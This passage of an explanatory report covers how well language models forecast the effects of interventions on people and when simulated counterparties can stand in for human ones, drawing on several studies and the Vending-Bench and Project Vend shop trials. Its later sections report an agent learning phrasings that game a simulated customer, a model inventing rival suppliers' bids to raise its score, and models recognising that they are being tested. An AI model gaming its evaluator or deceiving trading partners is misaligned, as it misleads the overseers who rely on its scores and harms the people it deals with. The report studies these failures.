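Newer models seem to judge effect sizes much better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took the plans of economics studies from two public registries and asked six models to forecast the results directly. She used only results released after each model's reported knowledge cutoff, the date its training data are supposed to end. Nearly all the studies were randomised experiments. One question was how much several arms of a pricing experiment would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something. This is close to what the van seller needs to know about a firm offer.

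Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote and reviewed the questions from the plans alone. They produced 14,103 questions, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 of them to a reported result. After she removed results she couldn't standardise and questions that didn't correspond closely enough, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The models answered without internet access and gave an expected effect and a range for each question.

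GPT-6 Astra had the latest cutoff, so Vivalt tested it only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median absolute error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that average and 0.040 for always predicting zero. The other five models had mean squared errors between 0.023 and 0.030 on the same questions, and GPT-5.1, the oldest, did worst.

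Astra's squared error was 47 percent lower than that of always predicting zero, compared with 10 percent lower for GPT-4's unadjusted predictions for the *Nature* archive. The experiments differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but other evidence also suggests that models now exaggerate effects less. When Vivalt fitted a line relating reported effects to Astra's forecasts, its slope was 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean that reported effects rose, on average, by as much as the forecasts did, and a model that doubled every effect would have a slope of 0.5.

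In Diplomacy, the plan with the highest predicted value tended to look better than it was, because a chance error in its favor had helped it rank first. A forecaster whose predictions are right on average at every level would be useful for planning, because its highest forecasts would also be right on average.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each range ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it should have contained the reported effect 80 percent of the time. Five models' ranges contained it between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time, and chance could explain the differences from 80. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, as its ranges contained the effect only 65.3 percent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors. In Freeciv, by contrast, true treasury levels fell below the models' 10th percentile about half the time at the longest horizons.

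A few papers account for much of the error. Astra's mean squared error corresponds to a miss of about 0.15 SD, nearly three times the median miss, because squaring gives large misses more weight. But no single paper determines the result, since the mean squared error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when Vivalt left out one paper at a time.

Three papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions, so the sample is effectively smaller than the question count implies. The plans for all three included findings from pilot studies, which could have given the models a rough idea of the results. When those papers are excluded, Astra still has a mean squared error of 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero, so the pilots don't explain its advantage. Vivalt gives every paper equal weight in these averages, so the three don't dominate them.

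Always predicting zero is an easy benchmark to beat. A more realistic one is to predict from earlier trials of the same intervention, as someone deciding on a cash-transfer programme would. Vivalt estimated how accurate this would be using an older collection of 47 combinations of intervention and outcome, predicting each paper's result from the other papers on the same combination. After she rescaled those effects to the size of the new ones, the mean squared error was 0.035. Astra's 0.021 is lower, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.116).

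The sample may also favour the models. It includes only outcomes that the authors reported clearly enough to match, from studies with fairly detailed plans, whereas a seller writing to a stranger has no such plan to read. Vivalt found that models tended to forecast studies with longer plans more accurately, though the relationship varied between models and between studies with and without a separate public analysis plan.

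These results don't show that asking for an effect works better than simulating people, because Vivalt also used newer models and different experiments than the *Nature* study did. Researchers would have to test both methods with the same model on the same experiments to find out.

### Field experiments and training on past results

Field experiments change something in people's ordinary lives, such as a school's incentives or a job applicant's name, and observe what happens. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) extracted 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers reporting such experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, a model chose between the true conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o, the best of the three OpenAI models tested, was right 78 percent of the time. All three models are now old.

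Random guessing would score 33 percent. But published conclusions usually report some effect, so a guesser who never chose "no relationship" might get close to 50 percent. The test also covers only the direction of an effect. Chen, Hu and Lu removed any numbers from the conclusions, changing "raises income by 30 percent" to "raises income", so a model that predicted every effect at twice its true size would still get a perfect score.

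The model answered each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71 percent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18 percent. It repeats its mistakes as reliably as its correct answers, so an evaluator can't identify bad forecasts by asking again and looking for disagreement.

Chen, Hu and Lu conclude that models struggle with complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is thin. Topics had a significant effect on accuracy only in combination with whether the conclusion was positive or negative in tone. In the version of the test where GPT-4o did best, topic and tone together explained less than 2 percent of the variation in accuracy, and even that could be due to chance (p = 0.319).

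Developers can also train models on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, their best model matched the distribution of people's answers 36 percent better than before fine-tuning (another version of the paper reports 26 percent). The improvement was 71 percent when they trained on some conditions of a study and tested on its other conditions. This suggests that a few real responses from the setting of interest could be more useful than many from elsewhere.

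But these figures measure how realistic the responses are, not how accurately the model predicts effects. Suppose people's average support for a tax is 3.0 without a message and 3.2 with it. A model that predicts 2.5 and 2.7 gets both averages wrong but correctly predicts an effect of 0.2. If fine-tuning moves its predictions to 3.1 and 3.1, both averages are much closer to the truth, but the predicted effect is now zero.

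### Results the model may already know

As with the resolved Polymarket questions, a model may have memorized a paper's results during training. Researchers call this leakage, and it would inflate the scores.

The *Nature* study guarded against GPT-4 recalling results from its training data by checking it separately on experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's cutoff. The correlations remained high. Chen, Hu and Lu made a similar check of GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, using papers from 2024. Accuracy was higher for those papers than for papers from any other year. However, GPT-4o may still have seen their results in training, because economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal publishes them.

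The description of the experiment can also reveal the result. Chen, Hu and Lu had Claude write the descriptions from the finished papers. They checked that no description contained a conclusion, but because Claude could see the results, it may still have emphasized the details that turned out to matter. Vivalt largely avoided this problem by using plans that researchers had registered for studies whose results weren't yet public. She acknowledges that some researchers might have revised a plan after seeing early results.

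Her other controls were also stricter. She excluded a paper if any of its findings had appeared earlier, even in a seminar abstract, a set of slides or a news report. She also asked the models whether they recalled any of the results. They reported recalling none from the papers she kept but recognised some from papers she had excluded, so the question can detect at least some leakage. Finally, she removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to about half the sample, in case leakage explained those successes. On the remaining papers, every model still had a lower mean squared error than a forecast based on the average of the other papers.

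Kolluri and colleagues kept whole studies out of the fine-tuning data, so the model couldn't learn those studies' results during fine-tuning. The results may still have been in its earlier training data. But the original model was trained on the same earlier data, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain why the fine-tuned model did better.

A model can recognise a published experiment without being able to recall its results. Shao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about an experiment that told Americans how many of their fellow citizens support action on climate change. The model recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts, but when they tested whether it could give the published figures for that support, it never did. A model might still vaguely remember the direction of an effect, which a question about exact figures would miss.

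### From a group to one person who replies

Researchers designed the interventions in these archives, applied them to groups, and usually delivered each one only once. A model negotiating or giving advice chooses its own next message and usually deals with one person, who will reply.

A forecast of the average effect can be right for a group and wrong for everyone in it. Suppose a message raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points for half of all buyers and lowers it by 10 points for the other half. A model that forecasts a 5-point increase would score perfectly against an experiment on the whole group. But in a conversation, the model has the buyer's earlier messages, including any objections, so it should be able to forecast the effect on her more accurately than the average does.

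To do so, it has to predict interactions, meaning differences in an effect between kinds of people or circumstances. Simulations seem to be worse at predicting interactions than main effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Some of Vivalt's questions concern effects on subgroups, but a subgroup still contains many different people.

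*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses Cui and colleagues' archive to train and test a model of human behaviour, but keeps only studies that can be presented entirely in text and completed without several rounds of interaction. This makes the data easier to use but leaves a further gap, because the data don't cover what happens after someone answers.

Later moves can reverse the effect of an opening move. In the van example, an experiment that stopped at the first reply would correctly show that firmness lowers the chance of acceptance from 0.6 to 0.4. But suppose a seller who opened firmly can follow a refusal with a better offer, which half of the remaining buyers accept, while a seller who opened softly has nothing left to concede. The chance of a sale after a firm opening is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is 10 percentage points higher than after a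 soft one. The model has to predict both its own follow-up and the buyer's second reply to forecast this.

The model's own messages may also differ from anything in the archives. Researchers usually test a handful of treatments they have some reason to expect will work. A model can write a hundred versions of an email and send the one with the highest forecast, which may be one no researcher would have thought to test. Astra's forecasts were nearly right on average for the researchers' treatments, but they may not be as accurate for messages chosen because their forecasts were high. Checking those forecasts would require randomly assigning real people to receive the chosen messages or to be in a comparison group.

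## When a simulated effect can stand in for a human one

Suppose people's average support for a policy is 50 points out of 100 without a message and 55 with it. Two simulators, A and B, produce these averages for the same question:

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Simulator A | 48 | 49 | 1 |
| Simulator B | 60 | 65 | 5 |

A is closer to people than B in both conditions, but it misses the message's effect by 4 points, while B gets the effect exactly right. An evaluator who checks only response realism (how closely simulated answers match people's within one condition) would pick A, but she needs B to score forecasts of the message's effect.

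The comparisons of simulated and real customers mostly measured realism, while the survey archives measured effects. Researchers have to measure both on the same simulated people to find out whether realism is a useful guide to effects.

### Realistic answers with wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026) did this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants received either no intervention or one of 11, such as reading that 99 percent of climate scientists agree about global warming, or writing a letter from their future self. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was the number of trees (up to eight) participants earned by doing an online task. Three small, older models then played every participant, based on a profile that included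 the person's age, country, education and politics.

Li and Ji compared the models with two standard regressions that used similar background information. The table shows average errors on a 100-point scale:

| Predictor | Error in individual answers | Error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 23.0 | 4.4 |
| LASSO regression | 23.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 |
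| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 |

The language models' errors were on average 1.07 times the regressions' errors for individual answers, but 2.10 times for effects. Two predictors can therefore be about equally accurate on individual answers even when one has twice the other's error on effects. The comparison doesn't show that a regression would do better on an untested intervention, because Li and Ji fitted the regressions separately to the people in each condition. The regressions, unlike the language models, therefore had data on how people responded to every intervention.

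Realism was also a poor guide to where the effects would be accurate. Across countries, models and prompts, the rank correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was 0.10, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. For GPT-4o-mini, only three of the ten countries with the most realistic answers were also among the ten with the most accurate effects. Some of this weakness comes from noise in the human data, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger than 0.10. Each country had only about 80 people per condition, and if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, sampling error alone would cause an average error of about 3 points in the effect.

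Choosing a prompt for its realism mostly made the simulated effects less accurate. Li and Ji tested several prompts on people from the control group, as a developer would have to do before knowing any effects. The prompt with the most realistic results showed the model the answers of six similar participants. When they used it on the whole experiment, errors in the simulated effects grew in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error for action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering, reduced the errors in 8 of 9 combinations. But its realism was mixed, so a developer choosing by realism would probably have rejected it.

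Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two more climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27 countries:

| Prompt | 12 countries: answers | 12 countries: effects | 27 countries: answers | 27 countries: effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 28.1 | 26.5 | 10.74 | 3.20 |
| Similar people's answers | 21.1 | 19.3 | 10.73 | 3.22 |
| Values and beliefs first | 29.7 | 4.3 | 11.51 | 2.91 |

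In both experiments, the prompt that produced the least realistic answers also produced the most accurate effects. But in the 12-country experiment, showing the model similar people's answers improved both realism and the accuracy of the effects, and in the 27-country one the prompts hardly differed. So realism doesn't reliably make effects less accurate, but it isn't much use for choosing between simulators.

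The largest errors concerned action. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action among real people, but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The model seems to predict people's actions from their beliefs, so a message that changes simulated beliefs also changes simulated behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because prompting for values and beliefs first raised the correlation to 0.75 and still produced the smallest errors overall. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one intervention, made little difference for another, and increased it by 8 points for a third.

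All of this evidence is about climate change, and newer models may well predict effects better. But even a few errors can bias an estimated effect if they occur more often in one condition than in the other. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90 percent accuracy. When the researchers used those labels in a regression, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

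### A buyer who changes with the offer

Branching is supposed to guarantee that only the action differs. In Freeciv it does, apart from the random numbers, because the saved game contains the whole state of the world. A saved conversation with a simulated buyer contains only the text so far. The text may specify that she is 30 and wants a van, but not how eager she is. The model fills that in as it generates her reply, and the offer can influence what it fills in.

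In the van example, half the buyers are eager and half are hesitant, and on average they accept a firm offer with probability 0.4 and a soft one with probability 0.6. Suppose a simulator reproduces each type's acceptance rates exactly. It generates an eager buyer 50 percent of the time after a soft offer but 60 percent of the time after a firm one, perhaps because the sellers in its training data were firm with eager buyers. Eager buyers accept a firm offer with probability 0.7 and hesitant buyers with probability 0.1, so the simulated acceptance rate for the firm offer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. Firmness then seems to lower acceptance by 14 percentage points, when the true reduction is 20.

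Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In their notation, A is the action, L is what the prompt specifies about the person, X is everything about her, and Y is her response. A simulated experiment measures

E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX.

In a randomised experiment on people, the last factor would be P(X | L) for every action, because an offer can't change who received it. When the simulator lets X depend on the action, comparing the two branches means comparing different people. The van sellers' records were misleading for the same reason, and running each branch more times doesn't fix the problem.

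An evaluator can check for drift by asking the simulated buyer, in a side conversation after each offer, about something the offer can't have changed, such as how long the buyer has been looking for a van. If the answers differ more between branches than between two sets of runs of the same branch, the simulated buyers have changed. Lin and colleagues measure the difference as half the sum of the absolute differences in the answers' probabilities, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. The comparison with repeated runs is needed because sampling noise keeps this measure above 0 even without drift.

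They found drift in simulated opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films, though two of the older models showed very little in the film conversations. Specifying more about the person often reduced the drift, but this depended on which details were added. In the surveys, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, and adding questions closely related to the topic then reduced it. The estimated effects changed over the first rounds of additions and then stabilized. A stable estimate can still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues don't claim to have removed all the bias. A question that has little to do with the hidden trait will also miss the drift, so the evaluator's question wouldn't reveal it if eager and hesitant buyers had been looking for equally long.

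### From simulated outcomes to human effects

Medical researchers have a similar problem with strokes, which take years to occur, so a trial may measure blood pressure instead. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) apply the theory of surrogate endpoints to simulated people in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They work at Spotify, where the practical question is whether a simulation can replace a test on users.

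Their method needs an earlier experiment on people. The evaluator simulates the same people under the same actions, so that she has a human outcome Y and a simulated outcome Y* for each. From these she learns a calibration function, which is the average human outcome for each simulated outcome and each kind of person:

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*].

She then simulates the new experiment, converts every simulated outcome with μ, and subtracts the average without the action from the average with it:

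effect = E[μ(X, Y*) | action] − E[μ(X, Y*) | no action].

Even simulator A could be useful, because a simulator doesn't have to resemble people for this to work. A's scores of 48 and 49 correspond to human scores of 50 and 55. If that relationship held generally, the evaluator could convert A's scores to human ones with μ = 50 + 5 × (A − 48), but the conversion would also multiply any error in A's simulated effect by five.

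Two conditions have to hold. The first is surrogacy, which means that once we know the simulated outcome and the person's characteristics, also knowing which action she received doesn't change our estimate of her average response. Suppose a flattering message also gets 49 from A, but people see through it and score 51. The calibration function turns 49 into 55 for both messages, so it's wrong about at least one of them, and any other function of A's score alone would have the same problem.

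The other condition, comparability, requires that simulated and human outcomes have the same relationship in the new experiment as in the old one, and that the old experiment covered the simulated outcomes that occur in the new one. A function learned from a survey may fail when people are spending their own money. If the simulated scores in the old experiment ran from 40 to 60, the human outcome for a score of 80 is also a guess.

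Random variation in the simulator's answers causes a further error. If Y* is a single noisy answer, the calibration function partly discounts it as noise and so shrinks the effect. In the simple linear case, averaging K answers per person recovers this fraction of it:

R = V / (V + σ²/K),

where V is the variance of the simulator's average answer among people with the same characteristics, and σ² is the variance of single answers around that average. If the two are equal, one answer recovers half the effect and ten recover 91 percent.

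Persson and colleagues tried the method on real headline tests by the website Upworthy. They used 417 pairs of headlines for the same article in which only one headline was a question, and had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times. These are the estimated effects of asking a question:

| Estimate | Effect on click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
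| People | −0.116 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The last two methods can fit curved relationships. Their remaining gaps could be due to chance, but their estimates still recover only about two thirds of the effect, so Persson and colleagues are generous in saying that these methods close the gap. Calibration was also easier here because it used other headlines from the same site, many of them phrased as questions.

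A correction learned in one setting can make estimates less accurate in another. GPT-4o-mini underestimated this effect, whereas GPT-4's estimates for the survey archive were roughly double the true effects. Halving GPT-4o-mini's estimate because of the archive result would have reduced it from 39 percent of the true effect to 19 percent.

Surrogacy can be partly checked on human data held back from the calibration, where the average of Y − μ(X, Y*) should be zero for each action. If it clearly isn't, either surrogacy fails or the evaluator has estimated μ badly. On the headlines, the linear calibration failed a pooled version of this test, and the other two calibrations passed. But passing on old actions doesn't show that surrogacy holds for a new one.

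Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that poor overlap can cause, 2B(TV₀ + TV₁). B is the largest size an outcome can have, and each TV, between 0 and 1, measures how much the old and new data differ under one of the two actions. When they calibrated on the earlier headlines and tested on the later ones, the limit was 3.3. A click rate can't change by more than 1, so the limit was too loose to be useful, although the actual error was tiny. They conclude that the conditions are hardest to justify for new actions, which is where a simulation would be most useful.

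### When the planner has learned the simulator

In a headline test, people write the headlines without consulting the simulator. A model that plans with a simulator chooses its message because the simulated result was good, which makes both conditions harder to meet.

Suppose that ending a message with a particular phrase raises simulator A's score by 2 points and has no effect on people. A model that tries a thousand messages on A will tend to find that phrase. The calibration function then converts the 2 points into 10 points of human support that don't exist. Surrogacy has failed, because at the same simulated score, a message with the phrase has less effect on people than one without it. Comparability is likely to fail too, because the search pushes scores above anything in the earlier experiment, and messages that rely on the phrase were rare or absent when the evaluator learned μ. Both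 conditions may have held for the messages people wrote.

An agent trained against a simulator can learn to exploit it without any intention to cheat. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that practised customer service with a language model playing the customer. When that model ran at a low temperature (0.1), one agent kept scoring well with it. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the agent's score rose at first and then fell as training continued. *LOGIGEN* attributes this to the agent learning phrasings that reliably got favourable replies from the training customer. Making that customer more varied reduced the problem.

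This doesn't show how the agent would have done with people. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, and a phrasing that exploits a habit common to all language models would work on it too. One such habit may be agreeing with the agent's mistakes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit this and optimise for the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. The judge that scores the conversations can also have quirks, so *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses different language models as judges in training and testing. An evaluator should do the same with counterparties. If a message loses most of its effect with a second simulator, she has found a problem without a human trial, but if the effect holds she still has to run one.

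### Correcting an average with a few human results

Suppose an evaluator has 200 persuasion tactics and simulates the effect of each. The average is 12 points. She picks 20 tactics at random and tries them on people too. For those 20, the average effect is 11 points in simulation and 5 points on people. Her corrected estimate for all 200 is

12 + (5 − 11) = 6.

On the 20 tactics, the simulator overstates effects by about 6 points on average, so she subtracts 6 from the full set's simulated effect of 12 and gets 6. She can reach the same estimate by starting from the human result of 5 and adding 1, because the 20 tactics were a slightly weak sample, with a simulated effect of 11 rather than 12.

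This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. The estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is, because she chose the 20 tactics at random. The simulator's average error on one random sample can differ from its average error across all 200 tactics, but over many samples those differences average out to zero.

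A bad simulator can make the estimate noisier, though. Suppose the effects on people have a standard deviation of 8 points across tactics, the simulated effects have one of 16, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. If she measures each human effect precisely, the average of the 20 human results has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the corrected estimate has one of 2.9. She would have done better to ignore the simulator. The version that Hullman and colleagues describe avoids this by giving the simulation a weight λ:

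estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (simulated average of all − simulated average in the sample).

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the estimate of 6. The best weight in this example is 0.25, which gives 5.25 with a standard error of 1.5. In practice she has to estimate the weight from the data, and 20 tactics is a small sample for that.

Adding simulated responses to human data has so far brought only modest gains in precision. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have been. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher still needs the simulator once she has enough human data to measure its bias reliably. Sometimes she does, particularly when human responses are expensive and precision matters.

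The same idea works within a single experiment. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study randomised trials in which researchers have predictions for everyone but observe outcomes for only some participants. They derive estimates of the average effect that are unbiased even in small samples, and provide software to divide a budget between human participants and predictions. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) adds that the model making the predictions must not be given the treatment a participant actually received or the participant's response. In that paper's test on a technology platform, such predictions added little to the information in users' earlier behaviour.

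The evaluator still has to estimate what one particular tactic will do. Suppose the best tactic in simulation has an effect of 30 points. With the standard deviations and correlation above, each extra point in simulation predicts only a quarter of a point in people, so the tactic's estimated effect on people is 5 + 0.25 × (30 − 11), or about 10, give or take 7. This is a better guess than the 24 points the evaluator would get by subtracting the average error, which assumes the simulator exaggerates every tactic by the same amount.

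Even 10 is too high if the tactic came first by exploiting a quirk of the simulation. If 10 of the 200 tactics exploit quirks, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them 34 percent of the time. If the sample includes one, it will barely change the average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses the same problem in experiments on people, where the intervention that came first among many may do worse in use. The remedy is to test the chosen tactic on new people.

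An evaluator interested in a model's choices in general can draw her random sample from those choices. For example, she could have the model choose a message in each of 200 saved negotiations, then pick 20 of the negotiations at random and test the chosen messages on people. The correction then applies to the average effect of the messages the model selects. It stops applying once the model has trained further against the simulator, because the model will then select different messages.

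A new setting also needs new human data. If the 20 tactics persuaded people to sign a petition, we can't rely on the difference of 6 points when the goal is to get them to buy a van.

### What to report about a simulated counterparty

The checks an evaluator can run depend on the human data she has. Li and Ji recommend comparing simulated effects directly with measured human effects where these exist. Otherwise, she can calibrate the simulation on similar experiments or run a small pilot. If she can do neither, she can edit the message and check whether the simulated responses change sensibly, but a simulation can pass this check and still give the wrong effect. Persson and colleagues suggest a larger pilot when the action is more novel, or when a wrong decision would cost more relative to the cost of each participant.

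At a minimum, an evaluator who uses a simulated counterparty in place of people should report:

- **The counterparty.** The model and version, the prompt, the temperature, and the number of runs per branch. A change to any of these calls for a new check.
- **Effects on people.** The simulated and human effect of each action she tried on both, with sample sizes and standard errors. What people say and what they do should be separate, as should different kinds of action.
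- **Size as well as order.** The average error in the effects and how far the simulator exaggerates or understates them, next to the error from always predicting zero.
- **Actions that don't work on people.** Hullman and colleagues cite a replication in which models found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. A counterparty that responds to everything will pass a test made up only of successful interventions.
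- **Drift.** Answers to questions that the action can't affect, compared between branches and between repeated runs of one branch.
- **How she chose the human-tested actions.** If she drew them at random, from what list, and whether anyone had used the human results to adjust the simulator. Results used for adjustment can't also serve as the test.
- **Actions the model chose for itself.** Their effects on a second simulator that played no part in training, and on people who took no part in the earlier tests.
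- **Where the check applies.** The population, the task, the stakes and the date. If there are no human effects to compare with, she should say so and use the simulated ones only to decide what to test next.

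## Real counterparties, and models that suspect a test

Pilots and calibration cover only the actions an evaluator thinks to try. A deployed system also meets people who respond in ways the evaluator didn't plan for. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run the same kind of business first as a simulation and then as a real shop.

### Customers who can't talk

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers.

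A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of sales, and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. A program then calculates each day's sales, adjusts them for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the range of products, and adds random noise.

Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, normal sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the model charges $2.40, which is 20 percent more, sales fall by 30 percent to 7 a day before the other adjustments. An evaluator could ask the model to forecast sales at both prices and check the forecasts by branching. *Vending-Bench* doesn't do this, and mainly scores the model's final net worth.

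Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. It sold nothing in one run, but in its best run it worked out that sales were higher at weekends, a pattern built into the formula.

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic ran Project Vend, which put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders say they kept almost all of the simulation's code and replaced parts such as the simulated sales. The shop therefore differed from the simulation mainly in its counterparties, although the model was also different.

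The shop lost money. Petersson said in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the main reason for the difference was that real customers could talk to the agent, while simulated customers could only buy or not buy. Anthropic's staff messaged Claude on Slack to ask for things it didn't stock, including tungsten cubes, which it sold below cost. They also talked it into giving out discount codes, which many other customers then used to reduce prices it had already quoted them. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claude announced that it would abolish the codes. Anthropic reports that Claude was offering them again within days.

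The spread of the codes matters for forecasting because the effect of an offer then depends on who else hears about it. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, and a 50-cent discount persuades one more person to buy. If nobody else learns of the discount, the shop earns an extra 50 cents. If 20 people who would have paid full price also claim it, the shop is $9.50 worse off. An evaluator who randomly gave codes to individual customers would measure this effect badly, because the comparison group would soon have the codes too. She would have to randomise by office or by week instead.

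Project Vend was a weaker test of dealing with suppliers because Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claude, and the email tool couldn't send real messages. Epoch AI says that Vending-Bench 2, a later version of the simulation, added hostile suppliers and delivery problems and built on lessons from real deployments. But a good result can depend on how the simulated suppliers react. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing rival suppliers' bids. A real supplier might check such a bid, or stop dealing with a customer who lies.

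### One shop is a case

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase, when weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic had switched to newer models, given Claude customer-tracking software, shown it what each item had cost, and required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts. We can't tell how much each change contributed, because there was no comparison shop in which only one of them changed.

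Anthropic also added another model as the shop's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

The customers were unusual as well. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. People at each site usually tried to trick the agents several times a day, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) acknowledges that this may make the tests less realistic. One customer persuaded an agent to sell him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Futurism reported that when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists test the system, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran up ruinous losses. Acceptance rates measured among people who want to see the system fail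 may predict ordinary buyers' behavior as poorly as simulated rates do.

Real records can also mislead the agent. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs gave first to Gemini and then to GPT. When the team asked GPT to justify the opening hours, it replied that the current hours were best because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. Answering the team required an intervention forecast of what the café would sell if it opened earlier, and the sales records had no information about that. Opening an hour earlier on randomly chosen days would have provided some.

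GPT seemed to be running the café better than Gemini had, but the two models faced different customers, because newspaper coverage of the opening had brought unusual demand while Gemini was in charge.

### Forecasting one's own effect on people

Anthropic's accounts of Project Vend include no scored forecasts of how customers would respond to a price or an offer. The closest thing is the delivery times Claude quoted, which were too optimistic at first and became longer and more realistic once Claude had to research them. Anthropic doesn't say how large the errors were.

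Moore and colleagues measured persuasion without collecting forecasts, and Vivalt scored forecasts of interventions that researchers had designed. To test a model's forecasts of its own effect, an evaluator needs to measure that effect and score the forecasts against it.

In a shop, the evaluator could have the model write two replies to each customer who asks about a product, one offering it at full price and the other at 10 percent off. Before she sends either, the model would state the probability that the customer buys within a day of each reply. She would then toss a coin to decide which to send. With 200 customers per reply and about half of them buying, she could estimate the effect of the discount with a standard error of 5 percentage points, provided customers didn't compare offers.

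That would take a long time in a small business. The shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in 2026 made 512 sales between early March and late June, according to Petersson. This is one reason to do most of the testing in simulation and use a human sample to correct it.

### A forecast for two possible counterparties

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Nolan (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I think you're testing me." Such awareness can make a forecast hard to interpret even if the model is honest and well informed.

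Suppose a model believes there is a 0.8 probability that its counterparty is a simulator, which would accept an offer 90 percent of the time, and a 0.2 probability that it is a person, who would accept 50 percent of the time. Its forecast should be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

In the sandbox, this forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.096, barely worse than the 0.090 for the correct forecast of 0.9. With people it scores 0.352, compared with 0.250 for the correct forecast of 0.5. The model's estimate of the human rate is exactly right, but an evaluator who read 0.82 as a forecast about people would conclude that the model overestimates their acceptance rate by 32 percentage points.

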